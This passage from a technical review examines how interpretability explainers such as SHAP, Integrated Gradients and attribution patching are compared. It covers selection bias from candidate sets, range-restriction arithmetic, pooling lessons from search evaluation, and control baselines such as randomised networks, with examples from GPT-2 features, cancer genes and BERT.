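| Averaging | 0.37 | | 0.57 | |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Every filtered vote scored better than the best single explainer, but combining all the explainers usually did not. The unfiltered Borda count is still useful because users don't normally know in advance which explainer is best, and it came within 0.01 of the best one on ImageNet. The benefit of filtering depended on the measure used. On a second ImageNet measure, based on whether masking changes the predicted class, the best single explainer scored 0.34 and the filtered votes scored 0.37 to 0.43, where lower is better.

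Xu and colleagues credit the improvement to the better fit with the noise formula, but dropping weak explainers might have had the same effect. Averaging the filtered explanations, or voting on equally good ones that don't fit the formula, would help separate these two possible causes. The fit also can't be used to detect errors that explainers share. The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues measured distances from the combined ranking, and explainers that share a mistake can cluster tightly around it.

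They also found that training models on separate parts of the data, to make their explanations more independent, made no meaningful difference. Splitting the data doesn't make the explainers' own errors independent, because two gradient methods can fail in the same way on every model.

Combining explainers makes most sense when they estimate the same quantity, as several noisy runs of Kernel SHAP with the same settings do. Averaging occlusion and Shapley values on the OR function gives each feature 0.25, which is neither the effect of removing that feature alone nor its Shapley value.

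## Is a comparison biased if it uses only the features one explainer selected?

Explainers that agree can still be wrong, so a better check is to intervene on each feature and see which explainer's attributions predicted the effects. But intervening on every feature is slow. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that rate chatbot answers, needs about 10 seconds to compute attributions for the 64 components of one such model, but about 30 minutes to measure the effect of replacing each component. Testers therefore often use one explainer to choose a shortlist of features, called the *candidate set*, and intervene only on those.

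Using only the features one explainer selected can bias the comparison for or against that explainer (the *selector*). Correlations often put the selector at a disadvantage, while counting how many important features each explainer found puts it far ahead.

### SHAP on the internal features of GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed ran into this problem in October 2026, when they tested attributions inside GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. At each word, a layer of the model holds a list of numbers that mixes many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The one used here has 32,768 features, each ideally standing for one concept. Researchers can change one feature, translate the result back into GPT-2's numbers and let the model continue.

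The study had four steps:

1. Train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.
2. Explain the probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and average each feature's attributions over 2,000 sentences. The probe's own weights serve as a fourth, free explainer.
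3. Increase one feature inside GPT-2 (*steering*) or set it to zero (ablation), and measure the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".
4. Compute the rank correlation between attributions and effects, once for their sizes ("importance") and once with their signs ("direction").

The main test steered 116 features at the last token of each sentence.

| Probe | Explainer | Importance | Direction |
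|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural | Probe weights (size only) | −0.011 | |

On the linear probe, the three explainers in the first row give the same attributions because they share a reference, as they would on any linear model. A majority vote would therefore have picked them over the probe weights, even though only the weights predicted direction. On the neural probe the three explainers differ, but none of them correlated with the measured effects above 0.28.

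Xie and Al-Moubayed give another reason not to use agreement to evaluate attributions. But their study doesn't show that the attributions are unfaithful, because the attributions explain the probe, while the interventions test GPT-2. A probe can detect sentiment from features that GPT-2 barely uses to predict "wonderful" or "awful", so an explainer that described such a probe perfectly would still get a low correlation.

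The near-zero direction scores on the linear probe have a simpler cause. Averaged over sentences, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe weight, $\bar{x}_j$ the feature's average activation on the test sentences and $\mu_j$ its average on 100 reference sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the bracket is mostly sampling error. Its sign is close to a coin toss, and multiplying the weight by it destroys the information about direction that the weight contained.

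The importance scores have a similar weakness. Their sampling error is larger for features with large activations, and the study also steered those features more strongly. SHAP's lead over the probe weights may therefore come from activation size, which affects both of the quantities being correlated.

### Sentence pairs with a known difference

A low correlation on ordinary text could mean that the attributions are bad or that the test can't detect good ones. To tell these apart, Xie and Al-Moubayed built sentence pairs that differ by a known edit. They either deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence or added a short clause, such as "it was wonderful", to a sentence without sentiment words. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" or "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the readout works, though not very reliably.

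They then tested whether each explainer ranks the features whose activation changed higher than other features, called distractors. The table shows the AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, and then the correlation between each feature's attribution and its share of the edit's effect.

| Explainer | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the edited sentence | 0.520; 0.254 | 0.792; 0.536 |
| SHAP, averaged over sentences | 0.509; 0.163 | 0.792; 0.458 |
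| Probe weights | 0.503; −0.099 | 0.610; 0.167 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed infer that attributions detect the presence of an influence better than its absence, but the two edits differ in other ways. The study reads the features at the last token, where an inserted clause sits, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. The insertion also adds several words, and the deletion removes one. Averaged SHAP does not depend on the particular sentence, yet it had the same AUROC on insertions as SHAP for that sentence. Some of the success on insertions may therefore come from features that often change and often have large attributions.

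This test also carries the study's clearest risk of selection bias. Choosing the features with the highest average SHAP attribution as distractors would have pushed SHAP's AUROC towards zero, because SHAP would have ranked highest the features it was supposed to rank low. Xie and Al-Moubayed noticed this and drew the distractors at random.

### Did SHAP lose points on its own top 20?

Xie and Al-Moubayed suspected that one version of the main experiment put SHAP at a similar disadvantage, because it scored every explainer on the 20 features with the largest SHAP attributions. By their account, this narrows the range of SHAP's scores but not of the others', which lowers SHAP's correlation relative to theirs.

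The table shows SHAP's importance correlation for different candidate sets. Here the study steered the features at every token, so the numbers for all 116 features differ slightly from those above.

| Probe | SHAP's top 20 | All 116 | 20 random features, one draw | 20 random features, mean and standard deviation of ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.356 | 0.241 | −0.083 | 0.264 ± 0.184 |
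| Neural | 0.471 | 0.210 | −0.298 | 0.189 ± 0.254 |

For both probes, SHAP scored higher on its own top 20 features than on the full set, but the increases (0.12 and 0.26) are about one standard deviation or less and could easily be noise. The other random draws show that the single draw was an unlucky one, so comparing against it misleadingly makes selection by SHAP look hugely beneficial.

The correlation on the 20 features with the largest positive SHAP attributions for the neural probe is harder to attribute to chance. It was 0.771, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.0001. If selecting features this way strongly handicapped the comparison, a correlation this high should have been very unlikely.

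The claim is about SHAP's score relative to the others, and none of these numbers measures that. The table that compares candidate sets reports only SHAP. If SHAP rose by 0.26 while Integrated Gradients rose by 0.40, selection would still have put SHAP at a disadvantage. Xie and Al-Moubayed argued for the relative handicap but didn't measure it. They could have done so without new interventions by correlating the other attributions with the same 20 effects.

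Selecting features by SHAP also restricts the range of the other explainers here, contrary to the claim that they keep their full range. On the linear probe, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are identical to SHAP, so selection restricts all three equally. On the neural probe, they correlate with SHAP at 0.62 and 0.42 respectively, so selection restricts them partly.

### The arithmetic of range restriction

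Statisticians know this effect from admissions tests, which *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) discusses. If a university admits only applicants with high scores, its students' scores are all similar, so they do little to predict who will do best. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) found the same problem with software that rates audio quality. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the software's ratings and human ratings both shifted considerably within a narrow band of quality.

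Let $A$ be the selector's score for a feature, $B$ a rival's score and $T$ the true effect. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for their correlations with $T$ over all features, and $r_{AB}$ for their correlation with each other. Let $u$ be the variance of $A$ among the selected features divided by its variance among all features. Malevergne and Sornette, in *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, a paper on stock-market crashes, show that the selector's correlation becomes

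$$r_A' = \frac{r_A}{\sqrt{r_A^2 + (1-r_A^2)/u}}.$$

This holds for normally distributed scores, and also for any other distribution with finite variance if the effect is a straight-line function of $A$ plus independent noise. Under the same assumption for $B$, the rival's correlation becomes

$$r_B' = \frac{r_B - (1-u)\,r_A r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\big(1-(1-u)\,r_{AB}^2\big)\big(1-(1-u)\,r_A^2\big)}}.$$

Suppose that both explainers correlate with the true effects at 0.5 and with each other at 0.6, and that all scores are normally distributed. Keeping the selector's top 20 of 116 features means keeping those at least 0.94 standard deviations above the mean. Their variance is only $u = 0.206$ of the original, so

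$$r_A' = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25 + 0.75/0.206}} \approx 0.25, \qquad r_B' = \frac{0.5 - 0.794 \times 0.5 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.714 \times 0.801}} \approx 0.35.$$

The two explainers are equally good, but the rival now appears better by 0.09. The test can even reverse the true order, because a rival with a correlation between 0.43 and 0.5 would beat the selector on this set.

The argument is therefore sound for normal scores, but it would be hard to confirm on one model. With 20 features, the difference between two such correlations has a standard error of about 0.25, so reliably detecting a gap of 0.09 would take around 60 independent comparisons.

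For the neural probe, the formulas predict that SHAP would fall from 0.210 to 0.10, Integrated Gradients from 0.152 to 0.06 and gradient times input from 0.195 to 0.14. Gradient times input would overtake SHAP because it correlates less with SHAP and so loses less of its range. Integrated Gradients would stay below SHAP. So even for normal scores, the selector doesn't always do worse than a rival that resembles it.

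The lower numbers are biased only when used to estimate how well the explainer orders features in general. A correlation of 0.25, for example, correctly describes how well the selector orders its own top 20 features.

### When selection raises the correlation

The result depends on $u$. Normal distributions have thin tails, so the highest scores lie close together. If the scores have heavy tails, the top features' scores can vary more than the scores of all features do. The table shows the example with other distributions of the selector's scores, again keeping 17% of the features and starting with correlations of 0.5.

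| Selector's scores | $u$ | Selector | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Power law (twice the score is eight times rarer) | 3.2 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Normal, selected by size but scored with signs | 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Exponential scores fall between the distributions where selection lowers the correlations and those where it raises them. Exponential scores above any threshold have the same spread as the whole distribution, so selection doesn't change the correlations. With power-law scores, both correlations rise, and the explainer that selected the features gets a slightly higher one.

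The last row applies to Xie and Al-Moubayed, who selected features by the size of their SHAP attributions. This keeps large positive and large negative values and drops those in the middle, which widens the range of the signed scores. Malevergne and Sornette show that, for normally distributed scores, the correlation approaches 1 as the threshold rises if both extremes are kept, but approaches 0 if only the largest positive values are kept. The warning about a handicap therefore applies to the importance scores, but for the direction scores the selection should be a slight advantage.

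Attributions in real networks can be very uneven. In one example from *reward-lens*, the three largest were 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. These gaps suggest a heavy-tailed distribution, though three values are too few to confirm this.

The study used a rank correlation, which heavy tails alone don't raise. Taking the exponential of every SHAP score would give the scores a heavy tail without changing their order, so Spearman's correlation would stay the same on any candidate set. The rank correlation does rise in the table's heavy-tailed example, because large scores there come with effects that stand out from the noise. Malevergne and Sornette also find that Spearman's correlation shifts under selection even when the underlying relationship is fixed, so switching from Pearson's correlation to Spearman's doesn't remove the problem.

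### Important features that the selector missed

Many comparisons count how many of the important features an explainer finds. If the tester checks only the features one explainer selected, this count favours that explainer, whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose 20 of 116 features are important, and explainers A and B each have 10 of them in their top 20, with 6 in common. If the tester intervenes on every feature, both have a recall of 50%. If the tester intervenes only on A's top 20, only 10 important features are identified, and recall is 100% for A and 60% for B.

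Now suppose the tester intervenes only on A's top 20. The tester finds 10 important features, all on A's list, so A's recall is 100%. B's list contains 6 of the 10, for a recall of 60%. B's other 4 important features get no credit because nobody tested them. If the tester scores overlap instead and counts untested features as unimportant, 10 of A's 20 choices count as right but only 6 of B's.

This matters most when the selector has systematic blind spots, as gradients do. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied *attribution patching*, the gradient-based estimate that Dhawan used for connections in the fly model. Here it stands in for *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and reruns the model. They found two common reasons why the estimate misses important components:

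- **Saturation**, as in the OR example. It affects attention heads that already give nearly all their weight to one word.
- **Cancellation.** Suppose a component's direct effect is 1 and its effect through later layers is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is twenty times too small.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a GPT-2 attention head that ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. A tester who took candidates only from attribution patching's top 20 would never measure this head. Adding a second-order term to the estimate moves the head up to 12th.

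In the *reward-lens* example, the two lists don't overlap. The three largest attributions went to blocks in the last three layers, and the three largest measured effects came from blocks in the first two. Across the 64 components, attributions and effects had a rank correlation of −0.445. The correlations for the other five combinations of model and topic ranged from −0.282 to 0.125, and each correlation in the experiment comes from a single pair of answers. The attributions measure only what a block adds directly to the final score, so they leave out what early blocks contribute through later ones.

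The risk of bias varies a lot between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.972 in one model and 0.097 in the other. A shortlist from attribution patching would closely match one from activation patching in the first model, but would be nearly random in the second.

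Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers with 20 components each to reverse or sort lists of numbers. The correlation between the size of a component's weight gradients and the damage from removing it was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. "Hidden Heroes" are components that rank much higher by damage than by gradient, and "Gradient Bloats" are the opposite. On the reversal task, removing two Hidden Heroes lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, while removing two Gradient Bloats lowered it by 10.1. A gap like this is expected, because the groups are defined partly by the damage from removal.

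On sorting, removing the Bloats did more damage than removing the Heroes. Removing one Bloat lowered performance by 3.1 points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average single loss instead of the sum. Each model had roughly two to four Bloats in the test, so the joint loss was about four to seven times the sum. This is still a large excess, which suggests that the Bloats can substitute for each other, like the two inputs of an OR.

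### The same problem in search engines

People who evaluate search engines have dealt with this bias for decades. No one can read every document for every query, so assessors judge only a *pool* of the top results from several systems. Documents outside the pool usually count as irrelevant, so a new system gets no credit for finding relevant documents that the pooled systems missed.

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues measured this penalty in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (September 2026). They compared 11 systems from six families and used a language model to judge everything the systems retrieved. They then left out one family at a time, treating the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. They measured the penalty in nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results.

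| Collection | Pairs of systems that changed order | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 0.008 |

The bias was small where the families retrieved similar documents. Nelson and colleagues report that judging each new system's documents removed all 19 reversals. This result was guaranteed because they defined the correct ranking as the one from the complete pool. Even that pool omits any relevant documents that none of the 11 systems found.

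Pools can still work very well. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) added five new search runs, three from neural networks, to a collection from 1999. Assessors judged 3,842 further documents and found only 158 relevant ones. The rankings of all 134 runs before and after adding these judgments had a Kendall correlation above 0.99.

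Voorhees and colleagues credit the original pool, which took the top 100 results from each of 71 varied runs, some involving human help. They don't expect shallow pools to be as reliable. Results for single queries were less stable than the averages. On one query, four newly found documents moved a neural run up 53 places.

A pool of attributions is likely to be worse than the 1999 collection. Many popular explainers rely on gradients, so a pool built from five of them may leave out features that all five miss. Also, an explanation of a single prediction is more like a single query than an average over 50 queries.

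Search evaluation also offers a way to avoid a shared candidate set. Nelson and colleagues note that some scores depend only on a system's own top results, so they don't change when the pool grows. The equivalent score for an explainer is the average measured effect of its own top 20 features. The tester must intervene on every explainer's list, but features outside an explainer's list can't affect its score. However, this score doesn't show how many important features the explainer missed.

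### Testing every feature

Intervening on every feature in the autoencoder removes the selection problem, but what Xie and Al-Moubayed call the full set contains only 116 of the 32,768 features (0.35%). Each had to be active in at least 5% of sentences and have a non-zero weight in the linear probe. The probe's weights were also one of the explainers being compared, so the full set still depended partly on one explainer's selection.

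This filter is milder than a top-20 list because it removes only features whose weight is zero. But the linear probe's training pushes as many weights to zero as it can, and when two features carry nearly the same information, it often keeps only one. GPT-2 may well use the one it dropped. If so, all four explainers are wrong to give that feature a score of zero on the linear probe, but the comparison doesn't show the error because the filter has removed the feature.

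Steering all 32,768 features on 1,000 sentences each would take about 33 million runs of GPT-2. A smaller test could steer 200 random features that the filter discarded, which would take 200,000 runs, compared with 116,000 for the features it kept. This would show whether many of the discarded features have large effects.

Intervening on every feature one at a time can still give a misleading ranking. In the sorting models, removing any single Bloat had almost no effect, so ranking features by their individual effects would place the whole group too low.

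Zhang and Wang measured the effect of every attention head and then scored all methods on the five with the largest effects. This choice of heads doesn't favour any method, but the scoring doesn't penalise an explainer for giving very large scores to ten useless heads, as long as its estimates for the five important ones are right. Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparison of search methods by counting how many model runs each method needs to find the components with the largest effects, so every useless component near the top of a method's list adds a run.

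### Random samples

A random sample of features favors no explainer, and its rank correlation is on average close to that of the whole set. With 20 features, though, the correlation is very noisy, as the standard deviations of 0.184 and 0.254 showed. Halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many features.

A random sample will also probably miss the important features if there are only a few of them. If 20 of the 32,768 features mattered, a random sample of 116 would contain 0.07 of them on average. Such a sample could show how well an explainer orders thousands of unimportant features, but users rarely want to know that.

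### The union of every explainer's top features

Another option is to pool the top 20 features from each explainer. In the example with normal scores, the two lists together contain about 31 of the 116 features, and both explainers' correlations with the true effects drop from 0.5 to 0.24. The comparison is now fair, but neither correlation measures performance on all features.

The union also distorts the correlation between the explainers, which falls from 0.6 to about −0.08. This happens because a feature that A ranks low can be in the union only if B ranks it high. Admissions have the same pattern, since applicants with low test scores may get in only if they have some other strength.

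Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP attributions for individual sentences with the averages over all sentences. For each of 100 sentences, they took the union of the top 20 features by each measure and set each feature to zero in turn. Most features with high averages aren't active in a given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so they repeated the analysis with only the active features. The table shows the importance correlations.

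| Probe | Candidates | SHAP for the sentence | Average SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Whole union | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear | Active features | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Neural | Whole union | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Neural | Active features | 0.077 | 0.371 |

When the comparison used the whole union of features, per-sentence SHAP won in all 100 sentences. When it used only the active features, per-sentence SHAP won in 42 sentences with the linear probe and 27 with the neural probe. The two lists were the same length, but many of the features in the average list couldn't have an effect.

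Xie and Al-Moubayed treat the second result as the real one, which is right if the question is how well each method ranks the active features. But a user who wants to know what influenced one sentence also needs to know which features played no part, so a comparison should also credit SHAP for the sentence with identifying those features.

In the direction test, SHAP for the sentence still scored higher even among active features, with 0.144 against −0.311 on the linear probe. This result is weak because the signs of the averages there are mostly sampling error. The same 100 reference sentences determined those signs for every test sentence, so the tiny p-value doesn't account for how the result might change with a different reference sample.

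### Taking turns as selector

The tester can also let each explainer choose the candidate set once, then average each explainer's scores. If two equally good explainers each score 0.25 on their own set and 0.35 on the other's, both average 0.30.

With more than two explainers, letting each take a turn selecting the features favours the one least like the others. Suppose three explainers each correlate with the true effects at 0.5. Two are near-copies that correlate with each other at 0.9, and the third correlates with both at only 0.3. If the scores are normally distributed, the correlation with the true effects on the selected features, averaged over the three turns, is 0.32 for each near-copy and 0.38 for the third. Each near-copy scores lower both when it selects the features and when the other near-copy does. Giving each family of similar explainers one turn would reduce the problem,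 but the tester would have to decide which explainers are similar enough to group.

Rotating which explainer selects the features is still a useful check. If the ranking of the explainers stays the same whichever one selects, selection is unlikely to explain the ranking. If the ranking changes, the tester should publish the result for each selector, not only the average.

### Weighted sampling

Weighted sampling tests promising features more often without excluding the rest. Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, developed it for search results. Applied to explainers, it estimates any score of the form $\sum_i \lambda_i e_i$, where $e_i$ is the measured effect of feature $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its weight in the score. For the average effect of an explainer's top 20, $\lambda_i$ is 1/20 for those features and 0 for the others. If each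 of $n$ draws picks feature $i$ with probability $q_i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{i_t}\,e_{i_t}}{q_{i_t}},$$

where $i_t$ is the feature picked in draw $t$. Dividing by $q_i$ corrects for the fact that some features come up more often.

For example, a tester could draw half the time from SHAP's top 20 features and half the time from the other 96. To estimate the average effect over all 116 features, the tester would weight each draw from the top 20 by 0.34 and each draw from the rest by 1.66. The tester can then use the same measurements to evaluate every explainer, including one invented later.

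The estimate is unbiased only if every feature that counts towards the score has some chance of selection. A fixed top-20 list gives all other features a probability of zero, which later weighting cannot correct. Features with a small chance of selection get large weights, so one unexpected effect among them can change the result considerably.

Kendall's correlation fits this form because it is based on counts of pairs, which Schnabel and colleagues can estimate by sampling pairs instead of single items. Spearman's correlation doesn't fit because a feature's true rank depends on the effects of all the other features.

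Someone who has used a shortlist can at least estimate how much was left out. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of components outside the shortlist and compare the average effect of groups that contain a given component with that of groups that don't. They use these differences to compute an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect outside the shortlist. The method assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so redundant components can make the limit unreliable.

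## Which controls and repeated runs does a fair comparison need?

Suppose that removing an explainer's top ten features lowers a logit by 20. To interpret this drop, a tester needs to know how far the logit would fall for a ranking unrelated to the model. The tester can find out by running the same test on a *control ranking*, which is one that should score badly. The tester also needs to run the explainer several times to see how much the drop varies between runs.

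### Rankings that should score badly

The simplest control is a random ranking. *Interventional Analysis of Evidence Faithfulness in Generative Cloud Removal* (2026) examines models that remove clouds from satellite images. It replaces the top-ranked 10% to 40% of the input regions with content from another scene, does the same to randomly chosen regions, and compares the damage. Both conditions use the same replacement, so the damage that any replacement would do cancels out. Random rankings can also expose a biased replacement method, as they did for zero replacement on EEG data.

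A random ranking of features is often easy to beat, since marking whatever stands out in the input may be enough. A simple statistic of the input, such as an edge map or the average value of each feature, is therefore a harder control. The explainer's own output for a network that has learned nothing useful, because it has random weights or was trained on shuffled labels, is harder still.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, explain why that last control matters. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, as it didn't correct for the number of locations it tested. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar problem because attribution and several other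 techniques can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

### The 2018 sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests for image explainers:

1. **Random weights.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, either from the output layer downwards or one layer at a time, and compare the new attribution map with the original.
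2. **Random labels.** Shuffle the training labels, train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of a normally trained network.

An explainer passes if its maps change substantially when the model's layers are randomized. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed however many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector.

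For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of the network, and the rank correlation between absolute attributions stayed high. With signed attributions, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Take gradient times input on a large image in which a fraction $p$ of the pixels are equally bright and the rest are black. Compare two networks whose slopes are random and unrelated. The black pixels tie at zero in both maps, and the bright ones come in random order, so Spearman's correlation between the absolute attributions is

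$$\rho = \frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p) + p^2}.$$

With 20% bright pixels, the correlation is 0.98, although the networks have nothing in common. It averages 0 if the attributions keep their signs and positive and negative slopes are equally likely. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a related pattern in models trained on handwritten digits with random labels. Methods that multiply by the input still produced explanations that showed the input's structure, while explanations from the other methods looked random.

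*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network, avoids Spearman's correlation because so many of its attributions are close to zero. It randomises the network with five different seeds and uses the similarity between the random networks' explanations as a baseline. This is a better baseline than a correlation of 0 because it accounts for the similarity that comes from the input and the architecture. For Integrated Gradients, the trained network's explanations were always less similar to the random ones than the random ones were to each other.

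### What passing or failing shows

Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. An explainer that used the model's weights only to seed a random number generator would pass both checks but produce worthless attributions.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) questions whether failing a sanity check is good evidence against an explainer. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights it, and the map for an untrained network may highlight it too. The two maps may then be similar because of the task, regardless of the explainer.

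They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one task, they joined a photo from one group of classes, such as an espresso, to a photo from another group, such as a baboon, and always labeled the pair with the class from the first group. For an untrained network, the example maps covered both photos. For the trained network, the maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation covered only the espresso, so guided backpropagation passed the test.

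The evidence is a set of example maps, not similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. The original failure still matters for explaining predictions on ordinary photos, because people couldn't tell from such a map whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the check may be too weak to help choose between explainers, since both explainers they tested passed on the new tasks.

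Another objection is to starting the randomisation at the top of the network. *Playing the network backward* cites *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) for the finding that structure from the input and the scale of the activations survive randomisation in this order. This can keep similarity scores deceptively high.

The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the conclusion of a randomisation test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left an LRP variant's maps with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but a structural similarity of only 0.45 to 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a vision transformer's built-in attribution map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after randomisation, while the overlap between the top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, about the level expected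 by chance. Two smooth maps without negative values nearly always have a high cosine similarity. Overlap is more relevant for users who look at the highlighted patches.

These objections affect how to read results like those in *FedXCrop* (2026), which explains a detector of crop diseases. When only the classifier and the last feature block were randomised, SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that its good localisation scores should be treated with caution. But when the whole network was randomised, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.18, so most of the difference appeared only while the early layers kept their trained weights.

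### Cancer genes from an untrained network

*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) uses several controls at once. Its model classifies tumour samples into 33 types from the activity (*expression*) of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy on test data. Gradient times input ranked well-known tissue markers highly, including KLK3, the gene for prostate-specific antigen, and ALB, the gene for the liver protein albumin.

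Grundy first tested whether the top genes overlapped with known gene signatures more than they would by chance, keeping the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. Grundy then replaced the ten top-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how much the classification margin fell. This margin is usually the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

| Ranking | Associations with known signatures | Fall in margin (logits) |
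|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 54 | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | more than random genes | 19.9 |
| Mean expression | more than random genes | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | less than 1 |
| Random genes with matched expression | 14.9 on average | less than 1 |

The signatures do not strongly support gradient times input, because mean expression and the untrained network (third and fourth rows) also produced significant associations that fitted the right tissues. This is probably because gradient times input multiplies each slope by the gene's expression. Tumours often keep expressing the genes of the tissue they grew from, so a ranking that follows expression will find tissue markers even if the slopes are arbitrary. KLK3 at the top of a prostate cancer list would make biological sense, but it would not be evidence of what the classifier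 uses. Grundy also notes that the signatures mostly reflect the tissue of origin rather than anything specific to cancer.

Replacing genes did separate the trained network from the controls, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the control. Gradient times input beat matched random genes by about 28 logits but beat the untrained network by only 8.7. The untrained network's ranking, which used nothing the classifier had learned, therefore achieved 70% of the same fall. Random genes matched on expression were too weak a control, presumably because the matching doesn't preserve which genes are typical of a tissue.

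The gap of 0.7 logits between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input is not a reason to prefer either method unless we know how much each figure varies. The plain gradient's low score also does not prove that its slopes are wrong, because a slope ignores how active a gene is, and replacing a barely active gene may change the output little.

The genes also changed when Grundy retrained the classifier from a new random start. The marker sets had an average Jaccard index (intersection over union) of 0.23, which for two lists of ten genes means fewer than four in common. Changing the model's settings gave an index of 0.20. The explainer isn't necessarily the cause, since the retrained classifiers may use different genes, but a list from one training run is a poor basis for claims about cancer.

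### Explainers with favourite positions

A control can also use data in which no feature should rank above the others. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated sequences of 20 random tokens, such as full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on this data with ten seeds each. The models could do no better than chance, so an explainer's top-ranked token should appear at each of the 20 positions equally often.

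On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text in ModernBERT. Its distribution over positions had a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.66 from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, while LIME's distance was 0.07 for the same networks. The preference also depends on the data. On sequences of 20 different punctuation marks, the plain gradient's distance in ModernBERT was only 0.05.

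Since explainers differed on the same networks, Kamp and colleagues conclude that some of the bias comes from the explainers themselves. They also compared the real position counts with simulated random choices, and in every case the distributions for the ten seeds were further apart than the simulated ones. This rules out sampling noise, but it also shows that the favoured positions changed from seed to seed. A tester who trained only one network could therefore mistake a bias specific to that network for a bias of the explainer.

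Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal the plain gradient's bias. Both were close to zero for every explainer because the models had learned nothing from any token. The top attribution is then just the largest of many unimportant ones, and a heatmap that scales every explanation to the same colour range would hide this from the user.

The preferences also appeared with non-random data. After the models had learned to recognise texts about cause and effect, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) above 0.98, Kamp and colleagues showed them every ordering of the same three sentences. An explainer without a position bias should pick each position equally often, but BERT's explanations favoured the last sentence.

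### Rerunning the same explainer

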